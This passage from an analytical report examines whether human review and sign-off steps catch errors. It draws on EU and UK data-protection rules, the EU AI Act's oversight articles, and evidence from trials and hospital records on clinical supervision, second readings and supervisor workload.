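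In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with poor scores. The judges were concerned that people would otherwise lack protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not be answerable for the decision.

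Under the judgment, the law depends on what happens in practice, regardless of the bank's organisation chart. This is close to the counterfactual test, but "draws strongly" is ambiguous in the same way as a low change rate, because a loan officer who follows nearly every score might have checked them all carefully or not at all.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK has put a test of this kind into its statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains what it takes this to mean in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The human should:

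- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. The reviewer must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as involvement.

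In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the attendance data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. The manager can catch a wrong total or a forgotten day of leave. But if the clock was faulty, the data would show the employee as late and the manager would probably agree, unless someone asked the employee.

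The ICO sets no minimum time for a review. A company that rushed its reviewer through every file could still claim to involve a human in each decision, and an investigator would have to challenge the quality of the reviews. A company that reviewed only a sample of the files, however thoroughly, would clearly fail. The rule is much stricter about whether every file is reviewed than about how thoroughly, perhaps because the first is easier to verify.

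Practice seems to fall short of even the basic requirement. ICO (2026), a draft impact assessment of the new guidance, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator also engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools. A key finding, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, was that employers often rely on these tools without effective human oversight.

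The new law might reduce nominal sign-offs indirectly. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The ICO calls the result "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. If a company can lawfully admit that a machine decides, it has less need to hire someone to click "approve". However, more of the checking then falls to the people affected, who have to notice the error and complain. Restrictions remain tighter for sensitive information such as health data.

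The ICO has not yet finished its new guidance, and the older version remains available until it does, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists the new guidance as forthcoming. The ICO also invited evidence on AI agents until 20 November. That evidence will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

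### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a third approach and regulates the equipment and staffing of review for "high-risk" systems. These include some systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

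Reviewers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. This is one of the few places where a legislature has named the problem, but awareness is a weak remedy because a reviewer can be fully aware of the bias and still have too little time to look for errors.

Article 14 has a much stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Both may still make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred image. The rule also has a large exemption, since EU or national law may lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

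The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". The article doesn't define support, which could well include enough time. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the logs it generates for at least six months. Many companies are not ready to prove that they meet these requirements. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that it is enough.

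Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The obligations for the first large group were due in August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under product safety law. Systems in service before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to support it.

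One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards, which are supposed to turn phrases like "effectively overseen" into something a company can test. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act overregulates, but the delay also leaves open what effective oversight will mean.

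### What the rules measure and what they leave out

The rules differ most in which conditions they take seriously.

| Rules | Time | Data | Authority | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare teaching rules | Presence at key parts; minutes for timed services | The patient or the image, with exceptions | Taken for granted | Two to four residents or cases at once |
| GDPR Article 22, with guidelines and SCHUFA | No minimum | All relevant data | Power and competence to change the decision | No limit |
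| UK test, with draft guidance | Before the decision applies; no minimum | Relevant data and factors | Discretion to alter the decision | No limit, but every decision needs review |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "Necessary support", undefined | Ability to interpret the output | Power to override or stop the system | No limit; two people for remote biometric identification |

Medicare's rules are strict about data and volume but barely mention authority, while the European rules focus on authority and put little emphasis on data and volume. This is probably because they were written in response to different failures. An attending physician clearly has the authority to overrule a resident, so Medicare's rules address the risk that the attending is absent. The European rules address the risk that an office worker who handles an algorithm's recommendations is present all day but may have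 no real power to depart from them. An approval step for an AI agent could fail in either way, so a company that copied only one set of rules would not guard against the other failure.

The AI Act is the weakest of the four on access to data. It requires that reviewers be able to interpret the output, but not that they see the raw data behind it. None of the European rules limits how many cases one person may review in a day.

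These rules create accountability mostly as a side effect. Under Medicare's rules, an attending physician risks a fraud claim for making a false statement about a scan, but not for missing a tumour in an honest review. Under the European rules, the organisation usually pays the fine, and the individual reviewer may never hear about it.

No rule in the table requires anyone to measure the catch rate. An organisation does not have to test its reviewers with seeded faults, count the errors they miss or even report how often they disagree with the work. An attending who was at every bedside, opened every scan, supervised only two residents and truthfully attested to all of it could therefore miss every error the residents made and still be entitled to the full fee. US state laws on insurance denials likewise focus on who makes the decision, often requiring that it be a clinician.

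## Trials and experiments on clinical supervision and review

Medicare's presence rule is mainly about payment, but several groups of doctors have run experiments on whether presence also catches errors. The results are mixed, partly because both "more supervision" and what it was compared with varied between studies.

### The resident's account and the patient

Gennis and Gennis (1993), in *Supervision in the outpatient clinic*, made the most direct comparison between a summary and the raw data. Attendings in a teaching clinic listened to a resident present a case, then recorded their own view of the diagnosis, the treatment, how ill the patient was and how well the resident had done. They then saw the patient and recorded their views again. After the visit, they often changed the diagnosis or the plan. They also judged the patients to be more seriously ill and gave the residents lower marks.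 They considered the visit valuable for managing the patient in 27% of cases and for teaching in 18%. Seeing the patients doubled their supervision time.

Each attending judged the same patient twice, so differences between patients can't explain the changes, though extra time to think about the case might explain some of them. A bigger problem is that the 27% is closer to a measure of how often attendings changed their plans than of how often they caught errors. The attendings judged for themselves whether the visit was worthwhile, and the study did not compare their revised plans with what turned out to be wrong with the patient. Some of the new plans probably corrected errors, and others may have reflected an attending's preference among reasonable treatments.

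The shift in severity is harder to attribute to the attendings' preferences, which would have made patients look healthier about as often as sicker. The presentations apparently left out signs of illness, and an attending who heard only the presentation could not have known that. This also makes it hard to save time by visiting only the patients who need it, because the attending would have to identify them from presentations that may omit the worrying signs.

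An older study suggests that many of the changes may not matter much to patients. *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care*, a systematic review by Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor (2017), describes a 1976 study of 300 outpatients treated by interns (first-year residents) and residents. Directly supervising these doctors improved neither the care they gave nor the patients' health.

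A misleading account of a patient's condition matters more in an emergency. *Effects of levels of clinical supervision during simulated ICU scenarios* (Piquette, Mylopoulos and LeBlanc, 2012) randomly assigned 54 residents to manage a simulated crisis in an intensive care unit (ICU) with a supervising fellow (a doctor in advanced specialist training) who was at the bedside from the start, came after a telephone call, or stayed at a distance. Distant fellows had to rely on the resident for information about the patient and to carry out the treatment. When the resident had misread the situation, the fellow also made worse decisions.

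Fellows often took control even from a distance, so a supervisor could be directing treatment based entirely on the account of someone who had misunderstood the case. Doctors who review an AI's consultation only from its notes may be in the same position. Piquette and colleagues analysed transcripts for themes rather than counting errors, so their experiment shows how a bad summary can mislead a supervisor but not how often this happens.

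### More supervision for teams that already had some

Kathleen Finn, Christiana Iyasere and colleagues tested closer supervision on the general medical wards of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston and published the results in 2018. Each of 22 attending physicians worked under two arrangements, in random order. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the trial covered 44 two-week teaching blocks. In one block, the attending joined the residents' daily work rounds, where the team discusses each patient and plans the day, and in the other, the attending did not join rounds on patients the team already knew.

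The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days. Medical errors were 15% less frequent when attendings joined the rounds (91.1 per 1,000 patient-days) than under standard supervision (107.6), but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five if joining the rounds had no effect (P = .21). Deaths, transfers to intensive care and lengths of stay did not differ significantly either.

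PSNet's *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors, patient safety* (2019), a summary on a US government website about patient safety, concludes that more direct supervision does not necessarily make patients safer. However, the figures are also compatible with a worthwhile benefit. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true values that fit the data reasonably well, are 85.8 to 133.7 errors for standard supervision and 76.9 to 104.0 for closer supervision, in which the attending physician joined rounds. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the effect of closer supervision anywhere between a third fewer errors and a tenth more.

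The control group was also closely supervised. According to PSNet, its attendings still supervised residents directly when new patients arrived, and they met the team later in the day to discuss the other patients. In *Is More Supervision of Medical Residents Always Better for Patient Care?*, an interview about the trial, Finn and Iyasere (2018) add that these attendings saw the patients every day and reviewed their laboratory results and other studies. Patients in both groups therefore had an attending who looked at the raw data and was responsible for their care. The trial compared a check made while the team was planning with a check made a few hours later, so it did not test what happens without any review.

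The later check might even have been more independent. Finn and Iyasere explain that the residents had some space to work out a plan by themselves, which the attending then reviewed. An attending who had already examined the patient could compare that plan with their own, while one who was present as the residents planned would have helped make the plan. Finn and Iyasere do not say whether the attendings examined patients before reviewing the plans, so this is only one possible reason for the small difference.

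Attendings' presence on rounds changed the conversation more clearly than it changed the care. Rounds averaged 202 minutes in both groups, but interns spoke for 55 minutes with an attending present and 64 without one. Among the more senior residents, 58% felt autonomous with an attending present and 97% without one. The numbers of orders, specialist consultations and scans were about the same in both groups. Attendings could have corrected the content of orders without changing their number, but there is no sign that their presence greatly changed the plans.

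The attendings thought that joining the rounds helped. All 20 who answered rated the quality of care favourably when they had joined, compared with 16 when they had not. *Taking The Training Wheels Off For Doctors In Training*, a commentary from the American Council on Science and Health, notes that they also felt they had more insight into the residents' plans. But they knew which arrangement they were working under, and the trial's registration, Mass General Brigham's *The Effect of Intensive Inpatient Attending Supervision on Medical Errors*, states the hypothesis that both safety and education would improve. A reviewer's sense of having been useful is weak evidence that the review caught anything, and the same doubt applies to the 27% in the clinic study.

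Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, tested the effect of having an intensivist, an attending who specialises in intensive care, in the unit overnight. Over a year, they randomly assigned weeks to one of two arrangements in a 24-bed unit at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. In some weeks, an intensivist was in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the others, residents staffed the unit and could telephone the daytime intensivists and fellows.

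Having an intensivist present made no detectable difference to any outcome among the 1,598 patients. Of the patients who had an intensivist there on their first night, 19% died in the unit, compared with 18% of those who did not. The researchers also found no significant benefit in the groups where they had expected the largest one: patients who arrived at night, the most severely ill, and those admitted when the residents were least experienced.

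These residents also had reviewers in both arrangements. The unit expected them to review every new admission and every critical event with a fellow or an intensivist within an hour, in person or by telephone. On a typical night without an intensivist in the unit, the intensivists at home took two calls and the fellows took two. An intensivist working in the unit typically evaluated four new patients and two others. The trial therefore came close to comparing review of a resident's telephone account with review by examining the patient, as Piquette and colleagues did in their simulation. An important difference is that in Philadelphia a full daytime team arrived every morning and could correct anything the night staff had missed.

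Kerlin and colleagues suggest that well-trained residents with a telephone may do as well as a specialist at the bedside, but they concede that an intensivist might save a few patients, too few for a trial of this size to detect. The confidence interval for deaths in the unit runs from 10% fewer to 28% more. In a unit where 18% of patients die, 10% fewer deaths would mean 18 more survivors per 1,000 patients. The main outcome, length of stay, is also an insensitive measure of review, because a doctor who stops a wrong dose at night may not get the patient out of intensive care any sooner.

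Studies of other hospitals have had mixed results. A 2012 study of 49 US intensive care units found lower death rates with night-time intensivists, but only in units where intensivists did not routinely care for patients during the day. That would make sense if review helps most where there was little of it before. However, Penn Medicine reports that a larger multi-hospital study, which Kerlin also presented in 2013, found no clear benefit in any type of unit.

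### A second opinion where there was often none

The clearest benefit appeared in a trial where many control patients saw only one doctor. Emergency patients don't stay long, so a single physician often manages the whole visit, whereas care elsewhere in the hospital includes handovers, ward rounds and staff meetings. The trial's protocol, *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors*, gives this as a reason to try regular cross-checks in emergency departments.

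*Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018) describes the CHARMED trial. Six French emergency departments each took part for two ten-day periods, one with cross-checking and one without. The researchers randomly sampled 14 adult patients a day from each department, or 1,680 in all. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the doctors held cross-checks three times a day, in which one doctor briefly presented a case and another gave feedback.

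With cross-checking, 54 of 840 patients (6.4%) had an adverse event, compared with 90 of 840 (10.7%) without it, according to JournalFeed's *CHARMED RCT*. That is 40% fewer, or one adverse event avoided for about every 24 patients. Near misses were also less common with cross-checking.

The second doctor in these cross-checks worked from a presentation, the kind of summary that had misled attendings in the clinic study. Reviewing a summary can evidently prevent harm compared with no review. But JournalFeed points out that the doctors in CHARMED were attendings, and their presentations may have been more reliable than a resident's. The second doctor could also ask about anything missing, because the cross-checks were conversations.

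Some of the benefit may have come from the presenter. Explaining a case to a colleague forces a doctor to organize it, and some presenters may have noticed their own mistakes before the colleague responded. The trial did not separate this effect from that of the colleague's review. If much of the benefit came from presenters correcting themselves, a reviewer who silently reads a finished AI summary is unlikely to achieve a 40% reduction.

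### How strong the wider literature is

In 2012 Farnan and colleagues published a systematic review of research on clinical supervision from 1966 to 2010. They found 24 studies with some kind of comparison group, in specialties from psychiatry to surgery, and concluded that adding supervision to already supervised work improved patient or educational outcomes. This is more encouraging than the results of the later trials in Boston and Philadelphia, but the reviewers warned that many of the studies were small, were not randomised and lacked objective measures of supervision. Without such a measure, a researcher may not know whether an attending examined the patient or was only present.

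American College of Osteopathic Internists (ACOI) slides on the review list only one study of enhanced supervision at night, with unclear effects. They also cite an analysis that attributed 54% of the malpractice claims it examined to inadequate supervision. This figure is a poor guide to how much supervision would help, because claims arise only from alleged harm and so exclude cases in which an attending was equally absent and nothing went wrong. Someone who knows how a case ended can also often find a moment when an attending should have stepped in.

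Snowdon and colleagues reviewed studies up to April 2015 from a broader range of health professions. Supervision improved the process of care, such as how closely staff followed guidelines, in 12 of 14 studies. It improved patients' health in three of six. Only three of the 17 studies reviewed were randomised trials, and none of those concerned doctors. Eight compared the same staff before and after supervision began, so other changes over the same period could explain the improvement.

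Much of the supervision in that review was also unlike a sign-off. Some of the most consistent gains came from resuscitation teams that discussed their performance afterwards. The two studies closest to an approval step found that residents in emergency care followed guidelines more closely under direct supervision. In one, with 376 patients with spleen injuries, the odds of following the protocol for avoiding surgery were four times as high under supervision. Both studies relied on past records, so the patients treated under supervision may have differed from the others in other ways.

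Snowdon and colleagues left out deaths and complications because an earlier review had covered them. That review linked supervision to fewer adverse outcomes in risky, invasive procedures such as surgery. Supervisors are unusually well placed to catch and correct errors in surgery, because an error is often visible as it happens and they can take over at once.

The trials in Boston, Philadelphia and France measured what happened to patients after any review. None reported how many errors the residents or doctors had made before review, so we can't calculate catch rates from their results. A supervisor might also reduce errors without catching any, if residents prepare more carefully for someone who will question them.

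Accountability hardly varied in the two American trials. In Boston, an attending was responsible for the patients in both arms, and in Philadelphia, an intensivist had primary responsibility every night, either in the unit or at home. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how reviewers would behave if they weren't accountable.

### Reading speed and team size

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues ran a small experiment on how reading faster affects radiologists' errors. They measured how long each of five attending radiologists normally took to report on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 others, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 reports (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed.

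The effect is large but very uncertain. By a standard approximation, the true increase could be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points, and even that range assumes the 60 reports are independent, although only five people wrote them. The result fits Lijo's search formula, under which halving the time raises a miss rate of 10% to 32%. This may be a coincidence, because the formula concerns the share of errors missed, while the experiment counted the share of reports with a miss.

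The researchers called their experiment a pilot and asked for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to an ordinary day's work (Sokolovskaya, 2015, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*). Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that two critics, Muroff and Berlin, accept small samples in a pilot but object to generalising from them to all radiologists.

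The relationship is much weaker in records of ordinary work. *Computed tomographic colonography* covers thousands of bowel scans and compares how long radiologists spent on scans they called normal with how many polyps they found. Spending 16% more time was associated with only 1% more detection. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors.

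These findings need not conflict with the experiment. In ordinary work, radiologists largely set their own pace, and a fast reader may be fast because of skill or an easier set of scans. Sokolovskaya and colleagues made radiologists work at twice the speed they would have chosen. A quota also makes reviewers work faster than they would choose, so the experiment is probably the better guide to a quota's effects, even though it was small. It is a less exact guide to checking finished work, because the radiologists wrote their reports from scratch. A reviewer starts with someone else's answer, which can speed up the search or end it too early.

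Giving each attending fewer trainees is another way to create time for review. At Harbor-UCLA Medical Center, a public hospital in Los Angeles County, a standard ward team had five trainees to one attending. *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* compares these teams with smaller ones, which the hospital created by adding an attending and splitting some standard teams into groups of two or three trainees. Residents and attendings in the smaller teams reported more time for patients and for teaching. Lengths of stay, readmissions and deaths did not differ. But the smaller teams admitted only 184 patients, compared with 990 for the standard teams, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in deaths.

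## Hospital records on second readings and supervisor workload

Hospital records cover far more cases than the trials, and they come from reviewers doing their ordinary jobs. Their weakness is confounding, because factors such as how ill the patient is affect both how much review a case gets and how it turns out. In *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, patients died more often after operations that residents performed under supervision (12.9%) than after those that residents performed alone (11.5%), presumably because senior surgeons had joined the riskier operations. The two risks were about the same after statistical adjustment, but researchers can adjust only for differences that were recorded.

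### Overnight scans read twice

In many teaching hospitals, a resident reads the overnight scans, the doctors on duty act on the resident's provisional report, and a senior radiologist reviews the original scans the next morning. Every correction leaves a written record.

*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) covers 993 CT and MRI scans from three weeks of nights at Nottingham University Hospitals in England. The consultants (the British equivalent of attendings) disagreed with the resident's report on 144 scans (14.5%). Most of the differences were minor, but 56 (5.6% of all scans) could have changed the patient's treatment.

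In 45 of those 56 cases, the resident's report did not mention the finding. A consultant who read only the report could hardly have added it, so these corrections are good evidence that the consultants looked at the images.

Other hospitals have made similar counts. Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues examined CT scans in Pondicherry, India (*Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, 2024). Yang, Lim and colleagues studied abdominal imaging in Incheon, South Korea (*Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*, 2022). Friedman, Merman and Chopra asked emergency doctors in Toronto to log the misreadings that mattered to them (*Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, 2013).

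| Hospital | Reviewed | Any discrepancy | Serious discrepancy | What counted as serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham | 993 CT and MRI scans | 14.5% | 5.6% | Could have altered urgent treatment |
| Pondicherry | 1,250 CT scans | 14% | 6% | Could significantly change diagnosis or treatment |
| Incheon | 1,132 patients, nearly all with CT | 5.6% | 2.6% | A potentially life-threatening finding, such as active bleeding |
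| Toronto | 18,185 images, mostly X-rays | Not counted | 0.15% | An emergency doctor thought it significant and logged it |

The serious rate in Nottingham is more than 35 times the rate in Toronto, but this overstates any advantage in skill that Toronto's residents had. Two thirds of the Toronto images were X-rays, which accounted for only three of the 28 logged misreadings. Toronto's rate for CT scans alone was about 0.5%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the hospitals counted. In Toronto, a misreading was counted only if a busy emergency doctor heard about the correction, judged it important and wrote it in a study binder, and nobody compared the binder with the radiology department's own records.

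Discrepancy rates also vary by type of scan within a single hospital. In Nottingham, consultants disagreed with 21.6% of reports on scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, 11.7% of those on the brain and 5.4% of those on blood vessels. A hospital that scans mostly heads could therefore report about half the discrepancy rate of one that scans mostly abdomens, even if their residents were equally good. One reason for the low rate in Incheon may be that the cases there began with a telephone question from the treating doctor. A resident who is asked "is there any bleeding?" knows what to look for.

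Case mix also makes it harder to compare residents. In Pondicherry, the discrepancy rate fell from 18% for first-year residents to 7% for third-years, but in Nottingham it did not differ significantly between junior and senior residents. Dean and colleagues suggest that senior residents may take on harder scans and may be more willing to commit to a diagnosis overnight, which gives the consultant more to disagree with.

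Some of the consultants' changes may reflect a preference between defensible readings rather than an error by the resident, as may some of the revised plans in the clinic study. Friedman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which residents' error rate outside normal hours was lower than the rate at which fully qualified radiologists disagreed with one another.

### Errors that both readers missed

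The discrepancy rate in Nottingham measures how often the review changed the first reading. It shows that the review was finding something but not how much it missed, because an error that both the resident and the consultant overlooked appears in the records as agreement.

The two readers agreed on 849 of the Nottingham scans. If both missed an error serious enough to alter treatment in 1% of those, and all 56 serious corrections were right, the consultants caught 87% of the serious errors. If the figure was 5%, the consultants caught only 57%. The discrepancy rate would be 5.6% in both cases.

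After two years, Dean and colleagues checked the notes and later scans of patients with discrepant reports and found no documented harm. This is reassuring about the errors the consultants corrected, but a tumour both readers missed would be among the 849 scans on which they agreed, and the follow-up did not include those patients.

In the Incheon study, Yang and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing the resident's reading with what surgeons, pathologists and treating doctors later found, as well as with the attending's report. A mistake shared by both readers could therefore be found. The chance of finding one varied, though, because over half of the patients had only medical treatment and follow-up, and a patient whose scan both readers call normal is unlikely to have the operation that would prove them wrong.

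The consultants in Nottingham also had the resident's report as they reviewed the scan, so their check was not independent, and they may sometimes have stopped searching too early because of the report. Vijayakumar and colleagues list a related weakness in their own study, in which they treated the final report as correct and did not have anyone reread the scans blind to the earlier readers' conclusions.

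A fair test of blinding would randomly assign which scans the senior radiologist reads with the resident's report and which without. It would also need a separate way to establish what was on each scan, such as an expert panel with access to the patient's later records. Comparing discrepancy rates would not be enough, because blind readers could produce more discrepancies without catching more errors. Two people who write reports separately will differ more often in judgement and emphasis.

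### Anaesthesiologists covering several operations

The best large study of how many cases a supervisor can handle comes from anaesthesia. An anaesthesiologist, who is a doctor, often oversees several operations at once while a nurse anaesthetist or a resident stays with each patient. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, used sign-in and sign-out times from 23 US hospitals to calculate how many operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering on average. They then matched patients on health, operation and hospital, leaving 578,815 patients for the comparison.

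When the anaesthesiologist covered more than one and up to two overlapping operations, 5.06% of patients died within 30 days or had a major complication. The figure was 5.25% for two to three operations and 5.75% for three to four. Between the lightest and heaviest of these loads, that is about one more such patient in every 145, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. All of these loads were within Medicare's limit of four cases.

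Confounding could have biased the result in either direction. The true effect of workload is larger than it looks if schedulers give a lighter load to anaesthesiologists with frail patients and the records don't fully capture that frailty. It is smaller if heavy loads fall on days when the whole hospital is short of staff, since overstretched ward nurses could account for some of the complications. Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that others need to replicate the finding. Burns and colleagues also excluded cases with much resident involvement, so the figures may not apply to supervising trainees.

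The study does not show what the busier anaesthesiologists failed to do. Two patients may have needed the same doctor at the same moment. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, modelled how often that would happen. They took a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital and marked the periods when an anaesthesiologist ought to be present, such as when a patient goes under, wakes up or has dangerously low blood pressure. Then they counted, minute by minute, how many rooms were in such a period at once.

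With one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, 12 anaesthesiologists cover 24 rooms. The model counted a lapse in supervision when 13 or more rooms needed an anaesthesiologist at once and the shortage lasted at least five minutes. At least one lapse would have occurred on 35% of days. With one anaesthesiologist for every three rooms, that figure rises to 99%. Increasing the average load per doctor by half therefore nearly triples the number of days with a lapse.

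Most of the lapses in supervision came before 8 a.m., because the first operations of the day all start at about the same time. When Epstein and Dexter excluded the time before 8 a.m. and ignored staff breaks, lapses fell to 14% of days with three rooms per doctor and to zero with two. Staggering the first operations would therefore help a great deal. Limiting how many cases a doctor supervises at once does not by itself stop the critical moments from coinciding.

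The model does not compare groups of patients, so confounding is not the issue, but its results depend on what counts as a critical moment. Some of the researchers' colleagues thought that an anaesthesiologist did not need to be in the room when an experienced nurse anaesthetist anaesthetised a healthy patient. On the other hand, any free anaesthesiologist could cover any room in the model, although a stand-in may be a weaker check when the patient is complicated and the two have never met.

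The lapses were also calculated, not observed. In a letter replying to the study, Abouleish and Stead point out that a hospital may delay an operation until the anaesthesiologist is free. Having too few supervisors would then delay operations rather than leave patients unsupervised. But everyone in the hospital can see a late start, while far fewer can see that a supervisor is missing, so staff are likely to face pressure to begin anyway.

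### Surgeons with two operations at once

Some surgeons deliberately overlap their operations. Junior surgeons begin the less critical parts of one operation while the senior surgeon finishes the critical parts of another, which saves the time usually lost between cases (Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit, 2022, *Double trouble with double-booking*). The practice is contentious, and Massachusetts General Hospital paid more than $33 million in settlements over it without accepting liability.

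Eric Sun, Anupam Jena and colleagues compared 8,224 overlapping operations with about 58,000 others at eight US centres. According to Harvard Gazette's *Overlapping surgeries mostly safe* (2019), 1.9% of patients died in hospital and 12.8% had complications after overlapping operations, compared with 1.6% and 11.8% after the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for deaths runs from 0.2 percentage points fewer to 0.7 more, and 0.7 points would be a large increase on 1.6%.

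The averages also don't show how results differed between groups of patients. Among those at high risk because of their age or other illnesses, 5.8% died after overlapping operations, compared with 4.7% after operations that didn't overlap. Among patients having coronary bypass surgery, the figures were 4% and 2.2%. A senior surgeon's absence plausibly matters most in such cases, because more can go wrong and there is less time to correct it.

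The researchers compared each surgeon's overlapping operations with the same surgeon's other operations, so differences in skill between surgeons cannot explain the results. But surgeons choose which operations to overlap. If they pick easier ones, in ways the records don't capture, the study understates the risk. Overlapping operations also took half an hour longer on average, perhaps because patients under anaesthetic were waiting for the surgeon. Some of that difference could also arise because longer operations are more likely to overlap with another.

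The study also used start and end times, which don't show who was in the room for which part. Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, similarly objected that a different study, of 87,000 operations, did not record what was happening during the overlap, how complex that work was or how experienced the people doing it were. The supervising surgeon's absence would count the same whether a senior resident was closing a wound or a junior one was attempting a difficult dissection.

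### How long before the attending steps in

Supervisors also differ in when they step in. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department*, studied 258,738 visits to three Taiwanese hospitals, nearly all to one large teaching hospital. For each patient, they measured the time from the resident's first order until the attending first changed or documented something. Their main outcome was whether patients who went home came back within 72 hours, which can mean the doctors missed something.

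Among patients whose attending became involved within 30 minutes, 3.2% made a return visit. The rate was the same for gaps of 30 to 120 minutes, but rose to 3.7% for gaps of 120 to 210 minutes and 4.3% for longer gaps. After adjustment for age, vital signs, other illnesses and similar factors, the odds of a return visit were 11% higher for gaps of 120 to 210 minutes than for gaps of up to 30 minutes, and 26% higher for gaps over 210 minutes.

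Chen and colleagues conclude that residents can safely work alone for up to two hours, but the evidence for that particular limit is thin. They divided patients into half-hour groups, then merged neighbouring groups with similar odds of a return visit, so the two-hour threshold came from the same data it describes.

Confounding is severe here. A puzzling illness takes longer to investigate, and only a patient who stays for hours can go for hours without a change from the attending. The typical patient in the half-hour group spent 93 minutes in the department, compared with 320 minutes for those with the longest gaps. The patients with the longest gaps may have come back because their illnesses were hard to diagnose, regardless of who was supervising.

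The death figures suggest that the adjustment was incomplete. Patients whose resident worked alone for 30 to 120 minutes had about a third lower odds of dying within a week than those whose attending stepped in sooner. The attendings probably went first to the patients who looked worst, and the recorded vital signs did not fully capture what they saw. This is more plausible than the wait for a senior doctor saving lives.

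Like the charts in the Medicare audits, the time stamps miss any review that the attending did not write down. In 4% of the visits that ended with the patient going home, the attending recorded nothing. Those patients were younger and healthier than the rest, and they returned least often (2.7%). All but three of these 8,489 visits fell between August and January, which looks more like a quirk of record-keeping than a seasonal drop in supervision.

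### Nurses' double checks of medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, which is one of the most common approval steps in medicine. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed these checks directly instead of relying on the signatures. Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared the observations with the patients' records to identify errors.

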